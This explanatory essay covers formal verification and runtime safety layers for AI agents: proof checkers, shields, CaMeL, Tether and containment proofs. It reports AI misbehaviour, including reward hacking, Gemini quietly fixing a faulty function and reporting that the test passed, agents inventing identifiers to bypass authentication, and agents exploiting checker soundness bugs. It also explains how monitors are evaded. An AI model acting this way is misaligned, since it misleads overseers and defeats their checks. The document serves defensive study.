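The second obstacle is that a proof needs a set Y of acceptable outputs, and nobody has written one down for open-ended conversation or general programming. Unlimited computing power would not remove this obstacle. Engineers can specify narrow properties, such as valid JSON output, but these leave out most of what people mean by acceptable behaviour. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on who asks and what they do with it, and neither fact is part of the network's input.

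Researchers work around this in the competition's sentence classifiers, one of which recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers rephrase a sentence in many ways, draw the smallest box around the resulting points, and use the verifier to check whether a 4,000-parameter classifier provably gives the right label everywhere in the box. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers. A new rephrasing could also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Such a classifier may still be useful as a filter around a larger system.

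Control tasks are the best case for verifying a learned policy, because their designers can state what is safe. To check a safety certificate in the competition, a verifier must prove that every state the certificate marks as safe meets the task's constraints, and that the policy's next action leads to another state marked safe. But these tasks have at most six state variables, and the proof assumes an accurate mathematical model of how the system moves.

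### Correct training code and a wrong policy

None of the results about training code applies to the policy. Certigrad's theorem relates a program to a loss function, whether or not that function is a good one. With error-free training code, the agent in the boat race would still have learned to circle the lagoon, and training in the scoring example would still have reinforced the overflow. A bug in the training code might have slowed the agent's discovery of the overflow, so fixing that bug could make reward hacking more reliable.

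A sensible loss function isn't enough either. Ladner and colleagues tested image classifiers trained to resist small changes to the image. One classifier labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, but the verifier could prove only 66.0% both correct and robust to changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the images, which leaves at least 10.9% for which it presumably found a small change that alters a correct label. Nothing in these results points to a bug in the training code. The training method reduced the failures it targeted but didn't eliminate them.

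Conversely, if a verifier proves that a network never advises a turn towards another aircraft, the proof holds even if the training code was full of errors, because it is about the finished weights. Engineers should check a network directly when it is small enough to verify and they can state the property it should have. For a large language model, testing the training code is still worthwhile because it removes one cause of bad behaviour and makes experiments easier to interpret. But any firm limit on what the model can do has to come from surrounding software that checks or blocks its actions.

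## Auditing a claim that software is verified

If surrounding software has to limit what an AI model can do, a supplier will eventually describe some of that software as formally verified. The term can mean that a theorem has been proved about the complete running program, or only about a simplified model of the program that nobody compared with the code. To evaluate the claim, an engineer can ask what property the proof establishes, which inputs it covers, which code it covers, what model of the machine it assumes, what trusted base it depends on, and which version of the software it applies to.

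### Six questions about lean-zip

lean-zip is a version of zlib, the widely used C compression library, which ten AI agents rewrote in Lean and proved correct. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk at the University of Minnesota, described the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

lean-zip's main theorem is that compressing any block of data smaller than 1 GB, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result returns the original data. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so an engineer who wants smaller files or a standard format needs other evidence. lean-zip also has proofs about parts of the compression format.

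The phrase "every possible input" overstates the round-trip theorem, which covers inputs only up to 1 GB. More importantly for security, the theorem covers decompression only of data that lean-zip's own compressor produced. A malicious file may contain other data, and the theorem doesn't establish what the decompressor will do with it.

The theorem is also about Lean functions, while the running program is compiled from C code that Lean's compiler generates from them. That code uses a runtime library to allocate memory and read files. The theorem therefore applies to the running program only if Lean's compiler, the C compiler and the runtime library are all correct. SampCert, a verified privacy library that Amazon Web Services uses, avoids the Lean compiler. According to Lean (2026), a custom tool extracts its code instead, so engineers have to trust that tool. Parts of a verified product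 may have no proof, as with the lean-zip module that reads ZIP archives.

The theorem here treats compression and decompression as mathematical functions, so its machine model has no memory limit, and running out of memory doesn't contradict the theorem. Anthropic and Theorem's model did include a memory budget, and seL4's proofs assume correct cache management. Rounding can create a similar gap between the model and the real machine in proofs about neural networks. Even a detailed processor model can leave out physical effects. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay by verification engineers, gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing nearby cells.

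The trusted base for lean-zip thus includes Lean's proof checker, the compilers, the runtime, the operating system and the hardware. An engineer also has to match the theorem to the installed release, because the theorem changed. By June 2026, Lean was presenting a form in which the caller sets a maximum output size and the guarantee covers all data up to that size.

### What 105.8 million runs found

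*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attack on lean-zip in April 2026. The tester removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to Claude, so that it wouldn't see that the code was verified and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six routes into the library, using AddressSanitizer and other checkers. It also wrote 48 files modelled on known zlib flaws.

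The fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they exposed two bugs that the proofs didn't cover.

One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime. To create a byte array with room for n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes, using the extra 24 for a header. If n was 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, much as the product wraps to 0 in the scoring example's flawed size check. The runtime then read a file into this tiny buffer as if n bytes would fit. The bug affected every version of Lean until 14 April, when Lean (2026) released a fix that reports an out-of-memory error instead.

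The other bug was in the archive parser, which had no proofs. Each entry in a ZIP archive declares its compressed size, and the parser tried to allocate that much memory without checking the declared size against the size of the file. A 156-byte archive with a declared size of several exabytes crashed the program. A 156-byte archive with a false size also triggered the runtime overflow, so this one check in the parser would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip, though the runtime bug would have remained for other Lean programs.

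The absence of memory errors is good evidence for writing such code in Lean, but weaker evidence that the proofs are valuable. Lean is a memory-safe language, so it prevents most of these errors whether or not anyone proves a theorem about compression. The unverified parser had no memory errors of its own either. Testing the round-trip theorem would also require checking that the final output matches the original.

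### Where earlier studies found bugs

Yang and colleagues (2011) tested C compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs for differential testing. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts that in CompCert, the verified compiler, they found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes. They also found a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted the 16-bit limit on offsets in certain instructions, so CompCert could produce an instruction that the assembler had to reject.

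Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. Through code review and testing they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, where real messages and files violated the proofs' assumptions. The rest were in specifications and verification tools, and none was in the proved protocols.

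These results support the value of proofs, since testers who looked hard at the proved parts found almost no bugs there. They also suggest focusing tests on the proof's assumptions. An engineer can turn each assumption into a test, for example by sending a truncated file, declaring a false size or making a disk write fail.

### False proofs that a checker accepted

The proof checker can have bugs too. A soundness bug lets it accept a proof of a false statement, and one accepted contradiction is enough to prove anything, including that a faulty grader is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents a second checker for Lean, explains that such bugs are rare and usually occur where the developers never thought to test. In the summer of 2026, people working with language models found several such bugs in Lean within a few weeks.

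On 22 July, Lean (2026) fixed a bug in its kernel, which checks each proof step. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to get any statement accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had simpler ways to cheat.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians believe this is true, but nobody has proved it. Kumar's proof was invalid. When a type's definition uses that type inside another type, the kernel builds an auxiliary definition. Some arguments disappeared from that definition before the kernel had checked them, so a malformed expression in them could go undetected.

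*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that the developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a reduced example. The false proof had also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. That copy did examine the hidden expression, but an unrelated bug made it accept that particular one. The bug had been fixed the week before.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a false proof that did not depend on a bug in Lean's kernel. One of Lean's string functions had a logical definition for use in proofs and a compiled version for running programs. Given a request for one byte at an enormous position, the definition returned an empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole original string. The proof command `native_decide` accepts the results of compiled code, so combining the two results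 gave a contradiction, which was then used to "prove" Fermat's theorem.

| False proof | What it got past | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Any statement, through Hulin's bug | A kernel running alongside malicious code | Exporting the proof and checking it in a separate process |
| Kumar's Collatz "disproof" | The official kernel and an older nanoda | Current versions of either checker |
| Trail of Bits' Fermat "proof" | The official kernel, with compiled code trusted | Inspecting the list of axioms |

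### When an adversary writes the proof

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay by two engineers, argues that Lean's developers did not originally design Lean to stop malicious agents. A Lean file can redefine the language's syntax and run arbitrary code while Lean processes it. Mathematicians find this useful, but it gives an attacker many places to interfere. If a company trains a model with Lean as the grader, the model can earn reward by exploiting a soundness bug, as it could with any other grader bug.

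Older ideas about soundness assumed a cooperative user. In the 2018 mailing-list discussion *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, considered a trick that would let a devious user hide a circular definition and prove that 1 = 0. He did not regard it as a soundness bug, because he thought users should take responsibility for their definitions. That position is reasonable if the user wants a valid proof, but it doesn't protect an engineer who receives millions of lines from an agent rewarded for getting them accepted.

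Lean's current guidance distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones. For the latter, the developers recommend a tool called comparator, which builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as data. Outside the sandbox, comparator replays the proof with Lean's kernel and checks that the theorem matches a trusted statement. This separates the submission from the checking process, as a grader needs, but the engineer still has to get the statement right and trust the sandbox.

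Defenders of proof assistants point first to the small kernel, the only part that has to judge a proof correctly. The kernel is only relatively small, however, and in August, Lean (2026) listed five definite soundness bugs among its recent fixes, two of which could get past comparator. One proposed remedy is to translate Lean's more complicated types into simpler ones and check the translation with a verified kernel for the simpler logic.

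Independent checkers help because an attacker then needs a compatible bug in each. Kumar's example shows that this is possible, though it took two unrelated bugs and an outdated copy of nanoda. Checkers that share a design are less independent. For example, Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part from the kernel. Anyone can now use Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* to check whether another implementation has the same bug.

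Banning extra axioms stops a different kind of attack. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics commonly uses three standard ones, but the Fermat "proof" depended on a fourth, added by `native_decide`, so a reviewer who banned extra axioms would have rejected it. The ban would not stop a proof that exploited the July kernel bug, which allowed a contradiction without any extra axioms. Axiom's proof-checking service lets users permit axioms whose names match a pattern, but its documentation, *verify proof*, warns that an adversary could give a malicious axiom a matching name.

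The solvers that automatic verifiers rely on can also give wrong answers. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a solver that several verification tools use. The bug could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

The two engineers disagree about how quickly experts can expose a flawed proof. One bet $256 that within a year an AI-generated Lean proof will pass comparator, attract expert attention and still take at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. The other bet against it, although he also expects more soundness bugs. He argues that an exported proof is inert data, which experts can examine with many different tools. For instance, Kumar's malformed definition causes an error before reaching the kernel if it is written as ordinary Lean source. Such checks would help once someone became suspicious, but a training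 run may accept thousands of proofs that no expert ever reads.

How much effort to spend on the checker depends on who wrote the proof. If a supplier's engineers wanted a correct product, a bad specification is a much more likely problem than a soundness bug in the checker. If an agent earned reward for the proof, an engineer should assume it may have exploited a bug in the checker, keep the checker up to date, and run a second, unrelated one.

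### Testing a specification

A statement is vacuous if it is true for a reason that has nothing to do with the code. Suppose the grader's precondition required the submission to lie inside the record but not overlap it. No call could meet both requirements, so a verifier would accept any code. An engineer can check for this by asking the verifier to prove a contradiction from the preconditions alone, or by finding one real call that satisfies them. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives a less obvious example, in which a proof that a translation preserves a program's meaning is almost useless because it assumes that the program always finishes.

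A specification can also be meaningful but too weak. An engineer can check for this by introducing a bug and running the proof again. The table compares the full postcondition with two weaker specifications on three bugs introduced into the verified grader.

| Bug added to the grader | Every write stays inside the record | The returned score is from 0 to 8 | Full postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
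| `n > 8` becomes `n > 9` | Still true | False | False |
| Every accepted submission scores 8 | Still true | Still true | False |
| `n > 8` becomes `n > 7` | Still true | Still true | False |

If the proof still passes after a harmful change, either the specification allows the bug or the tool is checking another copy of the code. A failed proof is weaker evidence, because the solver may have stopped without reaching a result. The engineer should therefore look for a counterexample. Some changes should also leave the theorem true, such as replacing `n > 8` with `n >= 9`.

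When the proof covers a model of the program rather than the program itself, engineers should run both on the same inputs and make sure nobody changes the program first. The same essay describes asking an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting function. Gemini corrected the function as it wrote the test, then reported that the test had passed.

Someone other than its author should review the specification. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company Succinct used Claude to formalise about 30 pages of unreviewed arguments for a cryptographic system. Claude wrote most of the proofs with little help, but people had to review the definitions and theorem statements over dozens of rounds. The formalisation exposed an error in the original paper, which claimed a kind of perfect secrecy when the protocol provided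 only a slightly weaker, statistical form.

Claude's statements also contained errors that were easy to miss. In some, a malicious participant had less information than a real attacker would have. Others reversed the order of "for every" and "there exists". For a quiz grader, "for every quiz, there is a submission that scores 8" is an ordinary requirement, but "there is a submission that scores 8 on every quiz" describes a serious flaw. The team found most of these problems only after putting the English and Lean statements side by side in a document. Dalal recommends writing the definitions and theorem statements by hand and using the model only for the proofs.

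### A checklist for the scoring example

Suppose a supplier offers the grader with the direct comparison, `n > 8`, and calls it verified. An audit could record the following:

| Question | What to request | Answer for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The full theorem, with a plain-language version | It rejects more than eight values; otherwise it copies them and returns the number correct |
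| Inputs | Every precondition, and the code that enforces it | Any count n, but the harness must supply n readable values outside the record |
| Code | The exact source or binary, and a list of unproved parts | The C source of `grade`, without `count_correct`, the input parser or the harness |
| Machine model | Integer sizes, memory limits and other running programs | 32-bit arithmetic; nothing else writes to the record during grading |
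| Trusted base | Everything that must work but has no proof here | The verifier, its solver, the compiler, the operating system and the processor |
| Version | A fresh proof run on the installed source, with current tools | The build should refuse a changed grader until its proof passes |
| Specification | A valid example, deliberate bugs and an outside review | All three bugs above violate it; a reviewer should still ask about blank and repeated answers |
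| Proof author | Whether the author gains when the checker accepts the proof | If an agent wrote it, rebuild it in a clean environment and use a second checker |

With these answers, an engineer can accept that neither the nine-value nor the billion-value submission will overwrite the score, provided the trusted base works. The score may still be wrong, because the proof assumes that `count_correct` counts properly. An agent that finds a bug in that function could get an 8 it didn't earn.

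## Building a small reliable core around an untrusted agent

The reliable core that Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 would have to keep the whole system within limits even though nobody can verify most of it. This is harder than proving something about a grader, which is only one component. Control engineers had already built similar cores for aircraft, and researchers have since adapted them to learning agents and language models. In all these designs, a complex component proposes actions and a small one controls whether they take effect.

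### Simplex and the last safe moment

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the system. A simple backup controller performs less well, but engineers can verify it. A switch monitors the system's state and transfers control to the backup while recovery is still possible. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on the well-understood control laws of the 747.

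Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards an obstacle, and the simple controller can brake with deceleration a. Once the brakes act, the car needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If the switch and the brakes take t seconds to react, the car first covers a distance of vt. The switch must therefore act before the distance to the obstacle falls to

vt + v²/2a

The stopping distance at 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a delay of half a second, is 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

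The formula treats the car's speed as constant during the delay, but an untrusted controller might accelerate. If it can accelerate at 3 m/s², the car reaches 21.5 m/s before the brakes act and needs 56.6 metres in total. With the switch set at 50 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s. A sound decision rule has to allow for the worst the complex controller can do until the simple one takes over.

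To show that the design is safe, an engineer has to prove three things:

- If the switch leaves the complex controller in charge, the car can still stop after the worst possible behaviour before the next check.
- From any such state, the simple controller stops the car before the obstacle.
- The complex controller can't delay the switch, change its data or keep control of the brakes.

None of these requires a proof about how the complex controller chooses its actions, but they do depend on accurate sensors and a correct value for a. On a wet road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the safe distance rises to 87 metres. If the engineer always assumes a wet road, the car brakes much earlier than necessary on a dry one.

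### Run-time assurance for learned controllers

Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014, with a human pilot as the complex controller. The system predicts the path of an automatic pull-up and takes control when waiting longer would mean hitting the ground.

Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture (2020) uses a neural network as the untrusted controller. It returns control to the network once the system is well away from danger, and it retrains the network on situations where the switch intervened. Retraining can make interventions rarer, but the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

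A safety filter interferes less than a switch, because it changes the proposed action only as much as necessary. Suppose the car is 54 metres from the obstacle and the network outputs an acceleration of 3 m/s². The switch would brake fully, while a filter could allow an acceleration of up to 1.8 m/s² and still leave room to stop.

A short formula identifies the states from which a car on a straight road can recover. More complicated systems may need learned certificates, like those for small control tasks in the 2026 verification competition.

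### Shielding

Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed a similar method for agents that choose from a list of actions. An engineer supplies a safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment responds. A program then computes the shield:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every state in which each available action might lead to a marked state.
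3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only actions that can't lead to a marked state.

Every unmarked state has at least one allowed action, so the shield never leaves the agent without a safe choice.

One of their experiments involved a water tank, and a simplified version shows why the shield has to look ahead. The tank must hold between 0 and 100 litres. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second, and with the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1. After each change, the valve must stay in its new position for three seconds. Once that time has passed, the shield allows these choices:

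| Valve now | Choice | Allowed when the tank holds |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Keep it closed | At least 1 litre |
| Closed | Open it | At most 94 litres |
| Open | Keep it open | At most 98 litres |
| Open | Close it | At least 3 litres |

A check that looked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 98 litres, and the tank could overflow a second later.

The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. If the agent receives the normal reward after a replacement, training does not discourage it from proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Penalizing unsafe proposals can discourage them. Either way, the agent learns in an environment that includes the shield, and training can reinforce actions that exploit any gap in it.

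The 2018 experiments also included grid worlds, a simulated car and Pac-Man. Shields prevented violations during training, and shielded agents often learned faster. But the environments were small, and the guarantee held only if the model was accurate. The computation also grows quickly with the number of variables. Twenty variables with ten possible values each give 10^20 states.

Language-model agents can face too many situations for this method, so newer systems check narrower rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour. One system it covers, Agent-C (2025), checks rules about the order of actions while the model is still writing a tool call, and steers it to a call that complies. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. ProbGuard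 (2025) uses recorded runs to estimate the probability of a future violation. It reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% in a study of household agents, but an estimate learned from past runs can't guarantee safety in new ones.

### When the check itself is uncertain

Some rules depend on a classifier, such as a detector for confidential text. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent tries to send text based on two messages to an outside service. The classifier assigns one message a 0.45 probability of being confidential and the other 0.25. A monitor that applied a threshold of 0.5 to each message separately would allow the agent to send the text.

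The probability that at least one message is confidential depends on how the two are related. It is about 0.59 if they are independent and could be as high as 0.70 if they are not. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute an upper limit that holds for every possible relationship, and block the action if that limit exceeds the threshold. This blocks some actions unnecessarily, since the true probability here could be as low as 0.45.

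The limit is valid only if the classifier's error rates are accurate. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't influence those errors, either because the inputs come from trusted sources or because the classifier resists manipulation. A learning agent that writes the text the classifier reads could easily violate this assumption, just as it can invalidate a failure rate measured on random tests.

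### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that protects agents from prompt injection, in which a model treats text in an email or web page as instructions. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model processes the untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. The policy could therefore allow text from an email into a summary but prevent that text from determining who receives the summary.

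CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The interpreter and its policies are the core, so an error in either could let an attack through.

### Treating the model as a source of arbitrary actions

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of an agent framework, the part of a harness that turns a model's output into actions. They assume nothing about the model's training or intentions. In Dafny, they represent the model as a procedure with no code, which may return any value of type `Action`. Each value is a structured request, such as one to read a particular file. The verifier must then show that the framework enforces its policy for every value of that type, in any order.

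Their theorem uses two descriptions of the framework, an abstract model and a more detailed one of how it operates. In each, an action a in state s produces an event e and a new state s′. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) determines whether that step is acceptable. If the framework rejects an action, the event has no outside effect. The theorem has two assumptions:

- **Safety of the abstract model.** Every step of the abstract model satisfies its policy, whatever sequence of actions it receives.
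- **Refinement.** The two descriptions start in matching states. For every step of the detailed description, the abstract model has a matching step with the same action. If the abstract step satisfies its policy, the detailed step satisfies its policy too.

Every step of the detailed description therefore satisfies its policy, however the model chooses its actions. For any run of the detailed description, we can build a matching abstract run one step at a time, using the same actions. The first assumption covers all sequences of actions, so it covers this abstract run. By refinement, each detailed step then satisfies the policy too.

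This argument is short, and most of the work for a particular framework is proving that both assumptions hold. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) also treats the model as an adversary that can act only through a typed interface. The paper is a proposal for software from Metere's own company.

### Every outside effect must pass through the layer

To apply the theorem to a running system, Moon and Varshney also need a condition they call effect exclusivity. Every outside effect available to the agent must pass through the verified layer and correspond to an event in its model. If the agent can open a network connection some other way, the theorem doesn't cover that connection. A sandbox has to close such routes, so the guarantee for the whole system also depends on the sandbox.

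Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, but a more capable agent may be better at finding a way around the layer. Effect exclusivity therefore needs its own evidence, as the Hugging Face incident illustrates.

The set of permitted actions also matters. If one of them can run any shell command, the layer can't restrict what the command does. In the scoring example, an engineer could define a submission action that holds at most eight values, so the grader would never receive nine. But a parser has to turn the model's text into that action, and Moon and Varshney trust the parser without proving it correct. An overflow in the parser would bring back the original problem.

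### The PocketFlow proof and its empty specification

Moon and Varshney applied their method to PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines, with four kinds of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. They believe theirs is the first deductive proof about an agent framework.

The file rule needs careful review. The published theorem uses a function called `StartsWith` to compare each path with the workspace's path. If this function only compares text and no other code resolves the path first, a rule for the workspace `/work` also permits `/work/../answers`, which is outside the workspace.

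Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs. To prevent them from simply describing what the code already did, the pipeline hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property. Each result then had to pass three checks before final verification:

- Dafny must accept its syntax and types within 30 seconds.
- Verification must fail when the pipeline strips the proof down to an almost empty version.
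- Verification must fail when a model inserts a plausible error into the proof file.

The researchers tried two agent programs, each with and without access to the code during specification writing. All four runs passed every check, but one specification contained an empty rule. Dafny took at most 2.5 seconds to verify each path through the programs.

That agent program retrieved documents from an approved list. The specification template had a list for tool calls but none for documents. When the model wasn't given the code, it used the tool-call list for documents, so the rule restricted which documents the agent could read. When it was given the code, it left the list empty because the program made no tool calls. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true in every state, and nothing restricted the documents.

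The checks missed this because they tested whether the proof as a whole could fail, not whether each rule restricted anything. Moon and Varshney propose checking that every rule applies to at least one reachable case.

The proof covers the detailed description of how the framework operates, and Dafny's compiler turns the verified code into Python. The trusted base includes that compiler, the policy and the conversion of model output into actions. Tests on both permitted and forbidden actions found no violations. The run-time check is simple, so the main drawback is that an agent with four kinds of action can do much less than one with a shell.

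### Tether and policies that depend on history

Coding agents usually need a shell, and whether a command is safe can depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. A monitor should allow the first upload and block the second. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a system that does this by running each command on a trial basis:

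1. Tether runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system, records its system calls and holds its network requests.
2. It translates the record into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading.
3. A monitor written in Lean checks these actions against the policy and updates a confidentiality label on each affected file.
4. Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the requests only if the policy allows them.

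In the example, the copy gives the report the inventory's label, so the policy blocks the second upload. The label would also follow the data through any number of temporary files. The agent's context has a label too, which rises when the agent reads a confidential file but not when it only copies one.

Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy in Lean. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. The proofs cover any initial labels and action sequences of any length, but not the translation from system calls to actions, where a missed copy could leave a secret file labelled as public.

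To test the translation, the researchers generated chains of file operations, carried them out by randomly chosen methods and compared the monitor's decisions with the expected ones. They also had a model attack the system on ten tasks. These tests exposed gaps, including a failure to track hard links, which give one file several names. After repairs, the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to zero. If each task counts as one independent trial, ten failed attacks are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

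The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system administration tasks. The table compares Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | Honest runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode, default rules | 86.9% | 35.3% |
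| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode, default rules | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 98.6% | 1.7% |

These are strong results, but the table includes only runs whose actions Tether can model. It leaves out attacks that use databases or background processes, which a stricter policy can block, and attacks that depend on meaning, such as harmful changes to a file the agent is allowed to edit. The researchers also refined the policy using benchmark runs, so it may do worse on new tasks, and because the attacks are recorded, the attackers can't adapt to the policy.

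Across both benchmarks, Tether wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 honest runs, or 4.7%. In 50 of them, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked, a change the user might want blocked anyway. In another 17, the agent ran commands, such as a search through every file, that opened secret files whether or not the agent needed their contents. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would wrongly block about 47 honest runs for every attack it stopped. Tracing system calls also slowed the experiments, although faster tracing methods exist.

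### The history must be complete and trustworthy

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, show that a monitor with poor records can flag many honest runs along with attacks. They applied five general rules to recorded runs. One rule, for example, required prior approval for destructive actions. On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of honest runs. For banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of honest runs.

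The AgentDojo records contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. Better monitoring software would not have helped. On a different set of 483 attacks, three independent monitors, including one with a formally verified kernel, flagged the same 347.

An attacker may also be able to write to the history. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that checks where information, such as a payee's details, came from. One planted line of text defeated a simple version of the rule in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The attack stopped working when the rule required the information to come from the result of a specific lookup.

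### Blocking an action doesn't complete the task

A safety layer can stop an unsafe action without helping the agent find a safe one. Sah and Sah (2026) measured this in *The Verifier Tax* using τ-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service. Their safety layer intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents safely completed fewer than 5% of tasks. The agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication step. The safety checks made conversations longer and more expensive.

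Dantas and colleagues treat this as their survey's most important finding about enforcement, but rate its certainty as very low because it comes from a single unreplicated study. The experiment used two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and larger models may recover better after a block. Agent-C's results also show that enforcement can improve task performance when the system helps the model find a permitted alternative.

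The invented identifiers come partly from a flaw in the policy. A layer could accept an identifier only if it came from a successful login, much as Kekatos and colleagues required a specific lookup. This would prevent the unsafe success, but the agent would still have to ask the customer to log in.

Simplex's designers solve this problem by supplying a second controller that can always stop the car. A blocked language-model agent often receives only an error message, and stopping halfway can itself cause harm. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight before the layer blocks the replacement booking. Tether can discard the blocked command's changes, but it can't undo a request that an earlier command has already sent. An engineer should therefore design the fallback along with the policy, such as delaying the cancellation until the new booking has passed its checks or passing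 the case to a person.

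## What a reliable core can guarantee for the rest of the system

Simplex, shields and containment verification limit what an agent can do without judging whether its plans are sensible. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed a "core" agent that could ensure reasonable behaviour from the rest of the system, but they may not have meant this kind of core. They could have meant a fixed core, which is a program that enforces a written rule such as "the agent never writes to the score file", or a judging core, which is a trusted part of the agent that decides for itself what is reasonable.

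The word "agent" suggests a judging core, since few people would call a program that checks file paths an agent. But the sentence ends a paragraph about verification, testing and sandboxes, which suggests a fixed core. The difference matters because a fixed core can be much simpler than the agent it restricts, while a judging core has to understand what the agent is doing. Amodei and colleagues also suggest having a second agent check whether the first deserves its reward, and they say the checker would have to be the more powerful of the two, "in a somewhat subtle sense".

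### Rules that a kernel can keep

Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether the small kernels already used in computer security to protect secrets could also keep a system safe. He concluded that a kernel can guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it shouldn't. This guarantee does not extend to faults of omission, in which the system fails to do something it should.

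Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, applied the idea to a road junction and set out Rushby's two conditions for a kernel to enforce a rule P:

- The kernel controls everything that P mentions.
- P holds after every possible sequence of operations, whether they come from inside or outside the kernel. In symbols, ∀α ∈ op\*: P(α), where op\* is the set of all such sequences.

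One rule for the junction is that two conflicting directions never have a green or yellow light together. Another sets the delay between one direction turning yellow and a conflicting direction turning green. If a traffic engineer requires six seconds at a particular junction and faulty control software requests the green light after five, the kernel checks the request against the junction's settings and rejects it.

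Junctions already had a separate hardware unit that monitored the lights, but it enforced only a general minimum of 2.6 seconds and would have allowed the five-second delay. The hardware unit could detect two green lights caused by a short circuit, which the kernel could not, because it did not control the wiring. The first condition therefore limits the guarantee to the kernel's commands, and Ammann recommends keeping both devices. Neither device guarantees that traffic will flow, since keeping every light red also avoids conflicting greens.

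### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), turned Rushby's informal conclusion into a theorem. He considered monitors that watch each step a program is about to take and stop the program if that step would break a policy. Such a monitor can't see future steps, or what the program would have done in other circumstances. Any policy it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

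1. The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
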